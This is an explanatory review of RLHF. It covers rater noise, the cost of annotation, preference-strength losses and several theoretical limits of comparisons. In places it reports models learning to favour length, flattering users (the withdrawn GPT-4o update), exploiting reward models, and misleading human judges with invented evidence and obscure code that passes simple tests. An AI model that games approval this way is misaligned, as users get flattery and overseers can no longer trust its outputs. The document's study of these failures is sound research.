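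By the same arithmetic, the 72 per cent agreement among Stiennon's raters implies an individual accuracy of 83 per cent. A majority of three such raters would be right 92 per cent of the time and would match a fourth judge of equal skill 78 per cent of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. They still collected only one judgement for most pairs, because they preferred to cover more pairs. Discarding the judgements of the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model, and keeping low-confidence judgements worked better than dropping them.

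The model is too simple because some pairs are much harder to judge than others. In Stiennon's project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent when both summaries came from the same RLHF policy to about 85 per cent when a supervised model's summary was compared with the Reddit user's own. Online RLHF therefore tends to collect the noisier comparisons.

Some disagreements between raters involve no mistake. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other says only that she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three the second. The comparisons recorded only this near tie, without the trade-off that a written comment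 could have included. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95 per cent on pairs they had discussed, though discussion may also lead people to give way without being persuaded.

Disagreement of this kind makes comparisons less efficient but not misleading, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over thousands of pairs. It is also hard to tell whether comments are less noisy, because agreement between comments is harder to measure. Two comments on one summary can differ because one rater is wrong or because the summary has two faults.

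### What a comparison costs

The price of a comparison depends mainly on how much the rater has to read. A comparison of two robot clips had cost less than a cent. Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid $1,000 for 2,000 rankings of two responses and 4,000 ratings of single responses, at $18 an hour. If all the money went on wages, each judgement took about 33 seconds. Scheurer's raters averaged 61.5 seconds to compare two short summaries. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions and answers were long and difficult, a plain choice took 419 seconds. At $18 an hour, comparing the summaries would cost about 31 cents and comparing the long answers about $2.10.

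These times affect how time-consuming a comment looks beside a comparison. Scheurer's raters took about three times as long to write a comment as to choose between two summaries. With the long answers, marking what was good and bad in each added only 9 per cent to the time, because the raters had already done the reading.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put the cost of human annotation at 50 cents to a dollar per example and model annotation at about a tenth of a cent. They estimate that the computing for training costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, so human annotation accounts for nearly all of the total. Their estimate covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It omits engineering, and PPO costs more to run. Even so, in a project of this size, using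 fewer human judgements reduces the largest cost, and replacing the human annotators with a model reduces it far more.

### What a bare choice leaves out

A comparison label records which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly. Developers often collect the strength of the preference too, then discard it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's raters for Llama 3 marked the preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then merged the top two levels and dropped the pairs in the other two.

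Liu's team propose keeping the levels by treating each as a probability. "Slightly better" might mean that 75 per cent of people would prefer this answer. With $d$ for the difference between the two scores and $z$ for that probability, the loss becomes

$$-z \log \sigma(d) - (1-z)\log \sigma(-d).$$

At $z = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the scores move apart. At $z = 0.75$ the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, a score difference of about 1.1, and rises if the gap widens further. A tie, at $z = 0.5$, pulls the scores together. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer scales predicted preferences more accurately, including on data unlike the training set, and adding some ties also helped.

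The method assumes that raters are right on average, like the 787 people in Francis Galton's report whose guesses of an ox's weight had a mean of 1,197 pounds, when the ox weighed 1,198. It also assumes that a rater who says "slightly better" means something like 75 per cent. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that comparisons can be put in order using a signal of strength of preference, such as how fast the rater answered or how many raters agreed.

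1. It groups comparisons within which the signal should mean the same thing, for example all those by one rater, since some people answer everything quickly.
2. Within each group it sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, and adds an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero at the bottom.
3. It trains the reward model to make that order probable. The chance that a comparison comes first is the exponential of its score difference, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the comparisons still to be placed. The same rule then picks the second, and so on.

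Suppose four raters agreed unanimously on one pair and split three to one on another. The reward model gives the unanimous pair a score difference of 1.7 and the split pair 0.5. The probability of the correct order is $0.67 \times 0.62 = 0.42$. If the two differences were swapped, it would be 0.17. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases, because it adds up a separate loss for each pair and the swap only reorders the terms. With a single comparison in the group, the new loss reduces to Bradley–Terry.

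The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. A reward model trained with agreement among raters as the signal scored 3.0 percentage points higher than an ordinary one on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It matched the ordinary model's score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Response time did not help, perhaps because the raters were also answering other questions. Using the strength of preference that raters stated themselves raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance.

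RLHF can learn more from comparisons than it usually does, and a baseline that ignores strength of preference is weaker than it needs to be. ResponseRank needed fewer pairs, but each pair took four raters, who could have judged four different pairs instead. ResponseRank measured the quality of reward models for text but did not train a language model with them, so how much they would improve a model's answers is unknown.

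### Longer answers

An error that most raters make in the same direction does not average out, so the policy learns it. The best-documented example is favouring longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model, which was trained on raters' choices, preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, both preferred it almost 90 per cent of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63 per cent of the time.

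*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from answer length. The researchers ran PPO on Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, with three public datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack infers preferences from votes on a technical forum. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was prompted to write both the better and the worse replies. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length.

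| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate of PPO over the supervised model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

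On WebGPT, raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal's team found that most pairs are hard and that the reward model stays unsure about them throughout training. The few pairs it learns confidently are largely those where the longer answer won, so it learns to favor longer answers everywhere, even where the shorter one is better.

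The policy with the length target, in the last row, averaged only 118 tokens on WebGPT, about half as many as ordinary PPO, and won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of the time, so the judges were not just rewarding length. Singhal's team suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers, so it had to reach the target by being more descriptive. A reward model trained on nearly 20,000 human-labelled examples did little better than a length formula containing one number.

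The researchers partly fixed the fault by balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the Stack data, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the same change left a reward model barely better than chance.

The model was small, only one of the datasets came from human raters, and the win rates were judged by OpenAI models, which may also favour length. But many later trials also use small models, public datasets and model judges. When a new method beats an RLHF baseline built this way, that baseline may have learned little more than to produce longer answers.

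### Confident and agreeable answers

Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misreadings of the request did.

The researchers then instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked 300 of the answers themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the answers, the correlation between how assertive people found an answer and how good they found it was 0.68. Some of this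 correlation may exist because good answers can justifiably be assertive.

The crowdworkers in this experiment scored answers and marked errors rather than choosing between two answers, and the bias appeared even when they were asked only whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers also showed them answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual as well as irrelevant, even though they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. Written comments depend on the same perception, so a rater who doesn't notice a false claim because it is stated firmly will not write about it.

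Raters also tend to reward agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic released with its 2022 RLHF paper. They used a regression on 23 features of the replies to predict which of two replies the crowdworker chose. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. With only these features, the regression was right on 71.3 per cent of new pairs, while Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model was right on about 72 per cent.

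A follow-up from November 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrows this finding. It covers the same Anthropic data and two other collections, and takes into account whether the user was right. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied on this measure, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. How much a dataset rewarded agreement depended on the subject, how open the user was, and the instructions to raters. Training on comparisons can therefore teach a model to flatter, but the effect may be much stronger with some datasets than with others.

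*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of training a policy against judges of this kind. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or a program it had written, was correct. After RLHF, they accepted more of the answers as correct, but accuracy did not improve. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tried.

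The model learned to mislead people without being trained to, because approval was easier to increase than correctness. The result depends on the time limit, and people with a whole afternoon might have caught many of the errors. InstructGPT, whose raters had detailed instructions, is a partial counterexample. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. That comparison includes the effect of the demonstrations, but it shows that training with human approval need not increase falsehood overall.

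### The raters, the reward model and the form of the feedback

Each of these errors has several possible causes. Much of the length bias comes from the reward model, which exaggerates a mild tendency in the data. The evidence is Stiennon's edited summaries and the contrast between a 55.7 per cent preference for length and a correlation of 0.72. The missed factual errors in Hosking's experiment came from the raters, since no reward model was involved. Anthropic's early policies gave exaggerated advice to seek therapy because the instructions required crowdworkers to choose the worse reply.

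Cases where the fault lies in comparison itself are much harder to find. The best candidate is a finding from Bansal and colleagues, cited in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, that preferences inferred from separate ratings of two responses often contradict a direct ranking of the same two. The form of the question seems to change the judgement, since AI raters also contradicted themselves in this way. Among human raters, the contradictions could be ordinary disagreement, because 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others gave the rankings. The finding does not show whether ratings or rankings are closer to the truth.

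These records rarely include comments by the same people on the same answers, so they can't show whether comments would work better than preferences. Hurried crowdworkers who choose a confident falsehood might also praise it in writing. Comments could still be easier to check, though these records don't show whether they are. If a rater writes that a date is wrong, someone else can look up the date, whereas a preference alone doesn't identify anything specific to check.

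The raters were also seldom the people who had asked the questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the customer wanted. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training data and 69.6 per cent of those made by other raters, so only a little of what the models learned was specific to particular raters. But all of these raters were contractors, and the users may have wanted something else, so one obvious remedy is to ask the users.

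### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

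According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Results from automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

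This episode was a failure of RLHF in the broad sense, as people often say, because the company trained a model on human approval and the model became flattering. But users who give a thumbs-up are rating a single answer, not comparing it with an alternative, and they may be pleased by what it tells them. According to OpenAI, the older reward signal had restrained the flattery. The company also changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. The episode is therefore strong evidence that approval can mislead in a real product and that ordinary testing can miss the problem, but weak evidence about comparisons by trained raters.

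### Reward signals in published training recipes

By 2025, few developers who published their methods relied on a single reward model trained on human comparisons. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward for the general stage of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules score whatever a program can check, such as whether an answer follows a required format. Another language model grades responses against a reference answer when one exists. A reward model trained on human preference data scores the remaining open-ended requests, which have no reference answer.

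*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) goes further in the same direction. DeepSeek trained the model's reasoning in mathematics and programming with rule-based rewards, because a policy can learn to exploit a learned reward model. For general helpfulness, it used a reward model trained on comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. According to the version published in *Nature*, DeepSeek applied this preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training against it led to exploitation. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI had the model compare its own answers using written rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), alongside tasks with checkable results.

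Price explains much of this shift, since by Wang and colleagues' figures a model's judgement costs several hundred times less than a person's. Models are also not obviously worse judges by the usual measure, agreement with human raters. On the pairs in *HREF*, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human raters 66.4 per cent of the time when it could also see a human-written answer, and the raters agreed with one another 67.0 per cent of the time. However, agreement on average does not rule out shared biases, and a model that learned from human preferences may well have learned a bias towards long or confident answers.

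Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits among the models' training methods, but doesn't state how much each contributed. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes differently weighted reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, but doesn't give the weights.

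The RLHF of 2022, in which PPO trains a policy against one reward model fitted to human choices, therefore resembles one component of these recipes. If written comments beat that baseline on summaries or open-ended advice, the result is relevant to the part of training where developers still use learned preferences. It is little evidence about mathematics or programming, where the alternative to a written comment is now usually an automatic check. Where a model makes the comparisons instead of people, written human comments cost much more than the comparisons they would replace, so they need a larger benefit to be worth the money.

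## What theory says a comparison can teach

Whether a comment is worth its extra cost depends partly on how much a model can learn from a comparison. There are theoretical reasons to expect it to learn little, but each depends on assumptions about the raters, the reward or the data, and some apply equally to rewards that don't come from comparisons.

### How many bits a label carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, and less if the rater is sometimes wrong. Take the earlier model, in which every pair has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability $q$, and suppose that either response is equally likely to be right. The label then carries

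$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about the right answer. The 70 per cent agreement among Scheurer's raters implies $q = 0.82$, which means 0.31 bits per label. A dataset of 5,000 such labels carries at most about 1,560 bits.

The real total is lower, because that figure treats every pair as a new question. If a reward model trained on earlier labels gives one response a 90 per cent chance of being the right one, another label adds only 0.12 bits. Repeated labels on the same pair also overlap. Three labels on one pair carry 0.64 bits, while three labels on three separate pairs carry 0.94, which supports Stiennon's decision to cover more pairs instead of labelling each one several times. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap even more. The longest rankings by Ouyang's raters covered nine responses and produced 36 comparisons each, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible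 orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that with enough data, fitting each ranking as a whole gives a more precise estimate than splitting it into pairs, as Ouyang's team did.

Still, 1,560 bits may be enough. Twenty reliable answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million, and at 0.31 bits per label the same task takes at least 64 labels. A pretrained language model can already write good and bad summaries, so the labels only have to select among things it can do. Christiano's simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons without any pretraining. The bit count limits how fast any method could learn from comparisons, but something else may be holding RLHF back.

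The useful information in a comment is the amount by which it reduces the learner's uncertainty about which responses are good. The comment's length is a poor measure of this. There are $50{,}000^{30}$ possible comments of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so specifying one takes up to 468 bits, but most of those bits concern wording. For example, "He is nervous, not terrified" and "Terrified is too strong, nervous would be right" make the same correction in different words. The useful information also depends on the learner, because a model that cannot connect the comment to the error gains nothing from it.

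*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes the same distinction for training data in general. When a policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt and each one passes or fails, the responses contain a lot of new text, but all the relevant information is in the rewards and comes to at most $k$ bits. The paper also notes that only the features of a response that matter are correlated with the reward, so averaging separates them from the rest. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to separate them, so the model must absorb many bits, only a fraction of which matter for the task. Fine-tuning on refinements has this problem because the model learns to imitate the wording of each refinement as well as the correction in it.

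The one-bit limit applies to any label with two values, including a program's pass or fail. For comparisons, it is easy to raise by asking raters how strongly they prefer one response. Meta's raters for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, which gives each comparison eight possible outcomes and up to three bits.

### Scores without a zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. A rater who picks the better of two excellent summaries leaves the same record as one who picks the less bad of two useless ones. Zhu and colleagues have to set the level by convention, requiring the reward model's weights to sum to zero, before they can prove that an estimate of the weights converges.

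This weakness does come from using comparisons, but it hardly affects the policy. Subtracting the variance-reduction term removes any constant shared by all the responses to a prompt, so the overall level of a prompt's scores doesn't change the updates. The level matters only if a developer uses the scores to compare prompts, for instance to find requests that the model handles badly. A rating would supply the level, as would a comment that neither summary is usable. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also work, and Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to this case.

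### Raters who want different things

Pooling the choices of raters with different aims causes more serious problems. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and, when a developer merges helpfulness and harmlessness data, the rater's instructions.

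They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Suppose raters compare a brief, a medium and a long answer to the same question.

| Share of raters | Order of preference |
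|---|---|
| 45% | Brief, medium, long |
| 30% | Medium, long, brief |
| 25% | Long, medium, brief |

The medium answer wins 65 per cent of its comparisons, the brief one 45 per cent and the long one 40 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks them medium, brief, long, an order that none of the raters holds. It ranks brief above long even though 55 per cent of raters prefer the long answer. A ranking that nobody holds is not always harmful. Here the policy would learn to write medium answers, which is a sensible compromise.

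The outcome is worse when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users each gain 1 from an answer that omits the grant and nothing from one that covers it, while the remaining 20 per cent each gain 10 from the answer that covers it and nothing from the one that omits it. Users prefer the answer that omits the grant by four to one, so its Bradley–Terry score is 1.39 higher. But its average benefit is 0.8, compared with 2.0 for the answer that covers the grant.

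A model fitted to ratings by least squares would get this case right, because it learns the average benefit. But a 10 from one user would have to mean the same as a 10 from another, which is doubtful because both Christiano's and Ziegler's teams found that people score inconsistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response rather than a single score. On Anthropic's data, the range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

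Comparisons don't record how strongly each user prefers one response to another. The missing context about users is a separate problem, because a reward model fitted to pooled ratings would lack it too. A comment such as "I needed to know whether I could afford this" supplies some context if the training method keeps it, but a developer could also ask raters about their circumstances and give the reward model their answers along with the comparisons.

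### Comparisons that leave a feature untested

Even if all raters want the same thing, the comparisons may not cover the differences that matter. Zhu and colleagues analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a response, with unknown weights $\theta^*$. In a language model, the features would be the internal state that the reward model's last layer reads. For the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit $n$ comparisons, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

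$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound on the error. The subscript $\Sigma$ is an important qualification. It means that the formula counts errors only to the extent that the compared responses differed in the features concerned. If two responses in a pair never differed in some feature, its estimated weight could be completely wrong without affecting the left-hand side.

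A policy trained to maximise the estimated reward can exploit such an error. Zhu and colleagues prove this using an example with four responses to a single prompt. The two features in their example could be, for example, a joke, which lowers the true reward by 1, and a cited source, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Joke | Source | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
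| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The data consist of one comparison between responses 2 and 3 and any number of comparisons between responses 1 and 2. Many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 give a precise estimate of the value of a source, but only one comparison tests the joke. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater has a 27 per cent chance of picking response 2, which has the joke. In that case the best-fitting weight for jokes is positive, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2 although response 4 would have been about 1 better. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would not correct this, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however many are added.

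A pessimistic estimate repairs the fault in three steps.

1. It keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, instead of only the best-fitting set.
2. It gives each response the lowest score that any of those weights allow, measured from a reference response such as response 3.
3. It picks the response whose lowest score is highest.

With only one comparison, jokes could still be very bad, so responses 1 and 2 get low scores. The value of a source is well established and slightly positive, so with enough data the method picks response 4, although no rater saw it. The method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

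Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to the kind of responses that raters compared. But it penalises a move away from the reference model equally whether raters have tested the new behaviour thoroughly or not at all. The theory also applies only loosely to real reward models. When the features change during training, the error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

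This weakness comes from offline data. A single noisy rating of a joke, or a single comment from a rater who happened to enjoy it, could mislead just as the single comparison could. For online collection, Zhu and colleagues suggest the direct remedy of choosing new pairs that differ in ways the earlier data hardly cover. Experiments with simulated raters have measured how much collecting comparisons online improves the policy.

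### One score for a whole response

In the joke example, the responses in each pair differed in only one feature. Real responses differ in many ways, and neither a choice nor a score shows which differences mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

A simplified case shows how much more data is needed when a response gets only one overall reward. Suppose a response has ten clauses, each independently good or bad with equal probability, and its reward is the number of good clauses. The effect of one clause can be estimated as the average reward of responses in which it is good minus the average reward of those in which it is bad. The true difference is 1. But the other nine clauses also vary, so with $n$ responses the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{9/n}$, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 225 responses. With 20 clauses it takes 475. If every clause had its own score,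 one good example and one bad example would be enough.

A policy gradient that weights every token by the same advantage has this problem with any reward for a whole response, including one from a program that checks proofs. In RLHF, however, the problem adds computation to the PPO stage, not human effort. The extra human effort is needed earlier, to train the reward model, which has to infer from the raters' choices which features made a response win. Comparisons are less informative for this than even scores, since a choice records only which of two totals was larger.

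Some remedies don't involve language. Christiano's raters compared clips of one or two seconds, which contained little to disentangle. PPO's value model is meant to divide the reward among the tokens. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) points out that process reward models, which score each step of a solution, recover feedback that a single reward at the end discards. A comment that identifies the bad sentence helps for the same reason, but just underlining the sentence would provide much of the same benefit.

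### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Training can also be slow when the reward model ranks every pair correctly and the gradients contain no sampling noise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. Reward variance depends on how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy is likely to produce, while accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

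For example, a policy might write responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and almost never write a garbled response D. One reward model scores D at −1, A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. A second model scores D at −1, A at 0.98, B at 0.99 and C at 1. Both rank the four responses correctly and use the same range of scores. With the first model, the advantage of C is 0.65 and the reward variance is about 0.15. With the second, the advantage of C is 0.013, a fiftieth as much, and the variance is about 0.00006.

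Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. By this formula, the minimum time with the second reward model is about 14 times as long. The bound applies to raising either the reward model's score or true quality. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that raises true quality quickly. This second proof covers only simplified policies in which each response has its own adjustable parameter.

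To test the idea, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a policy gradient method simpler than PPO. A strong public reward model stood in for true quality and labelled all the comparisons. They adjusted every reward to the same overall scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the starting policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
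| Reward model trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model trained on an existing dataset's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The stand-in for true quality | 0.256 | 100% |
| The same ranking with its scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward in the last row improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than training directly on the stand-in for true quality. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the stand-in and could reverse. Across six reward models (the five trained ones and the one with its scores pushed together), the gain in true quality after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the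 design, which deliberately included an accurate reward with poorly spread scores. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that separates responses widely but wrongly trains the policy toward the wrong responses.

The theorem covers any reward that a policy gradient maximises, so none of this is specific to comparisons. But the table suggests that offline data make the problem worse. The reward model trained on an existing dataset had half the variance of the one trained on the policy's own pairs, and was also less accurate on the policy's responses.

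Razin and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments with public reward models, that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. A trial that uses RLHF as a baseline and pairs a downloaded reward model with a new policy may therefore make RLHF look slow for reasons unrelated to human feedback. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

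### What a comment adds in theory

The arguments so far concern the limits of comparisons and scores. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) ask how much comments could speed up learning. Their learner makes an attempt, reads a comment on it and tries again, without seeing a reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the task fully enough to determine how good any attempt is, and discards those that each comment contradicts.

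The transfer eluder dimension measures the difficulty of a task. It is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the comments on earlier attempts always leave the reward of the next one uncertain. The reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but disagree about it by more than a small tolerance.

Their main example is a problem whose solution has $L$ steps, with $S$ candidates for each step and one correct sequence. The right-hand column of the table gives each formula's value for $S = 10$ and $L = 5$, ignoring constant factors.

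| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | With $S = 10$, $L = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $S \times L$ | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

A learner told only whether an attempt passed or failed has to try whole combinations of steps, because an attempt with four correct steps fails just like an attempt with none. If it is told where the first error is, it can settle the steps one at a time, trying at most ten candidates for each. If it is given a correction, it doesn't need to search within each step either.

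Locating the error brings by far the largest improvement, from 100,000 to 50, and requires only a number, which a process reward model or a rater's mark could supply. Language is more useful for correcting the error, which reduces 50 to 5.

This example sets language feedback against a pass-or-fail reward, and Xu and colleagues do not include comparisons in it. Learning from comparisons could take far fewer than 100,000 attempts. Suppose a rater always prefers the attempt that goes wrong later. The learner can compare two attempts that differ only in their first step, keep the first step of the preferred attempt, and test it against each of the other candidates in turn. After nine comparisons it has the correct first step, because a correct step always beats a wrong one. Repeating this for all five steps takes 45 comparisons, about the same as when the learner is told where the first error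 is. This requires a rater who notices partial progress and pairs designed to differ in one step, whereas RLHF usually compares whatever the policy generates. Still, the exponential advantage in the table is only over rewards that ignore partial progress, which comparisons can take into account.

Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result: if the comments always let the learner distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards, learning from comments is no harder, by the paper's measure, than learning from rewards. Many useful comments don't meet this condition. For example, "He is nervous, not terrified" corrects a fault without indicating how good the summary is overall. Xu and colleagues point out that such comments can still make a task easy, such as by revealing the best response.

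Their guarantees also assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's set, that the learner can reliably detect when a comment contradicts a hypothesis, and that comments on average fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Raters who overlook confident falsehoods would violate the last assumption. Xu and colleagues derive a method from the theory that prompts a language model to propose and test hypotheses, and they tried it on Battleship and Minesweeper. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the theory describes learning within one session rather than the training of a policy.

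### When almost every attempt fails

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the early stage of training, when the policy still writes the same responses as the starting model, with a reward that is zero unless the attempt succeeds. Let $e$ be the starting model's success rate. In the simplest policy gradient, a failed attempt contributes nothing to the update. Along any one direction in parameter space, the average contribution and the average squared contribution are therefore both proportional to $e$. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the first divided by the square root of the second, is then at most $\sqrt{e}$. The number of attempts needed to learn even whether to move forwards or backwards along that direction grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is on the order of $1/e$. If one attempt in a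 thousand succeeds, the ratio is at most 0.03 and the policy needs about a thousand attempts.

More sampling is not always enough. Song and colleagues show that a model's successful outputs may be so similar that training on rewards barely changes some parts of its representation, the internal features from which it computes its output. If the model must change those parts to improve, training on rewards alone can stall even with exact gradients.

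Song and colleagues' other proposition concerns a method that also trains the policy to predict the critique of each response. Every attempt receives a critique, even a failed one, so the policy always has something to learn from. They prove that predicting critiques changes the representation in the directions that rewards barely affect, assuming that the critiques vary enough and that the model's initial predictions have a consistent error. They state that they do not prove any improvement in reward. Their assumptions describe only how the critiques affect the representation, so critiques irrelevant to quality could satisfy them too. The evidence that predicting critiques helps has to come from their experiments, which compared the method with training on scalar rewards.

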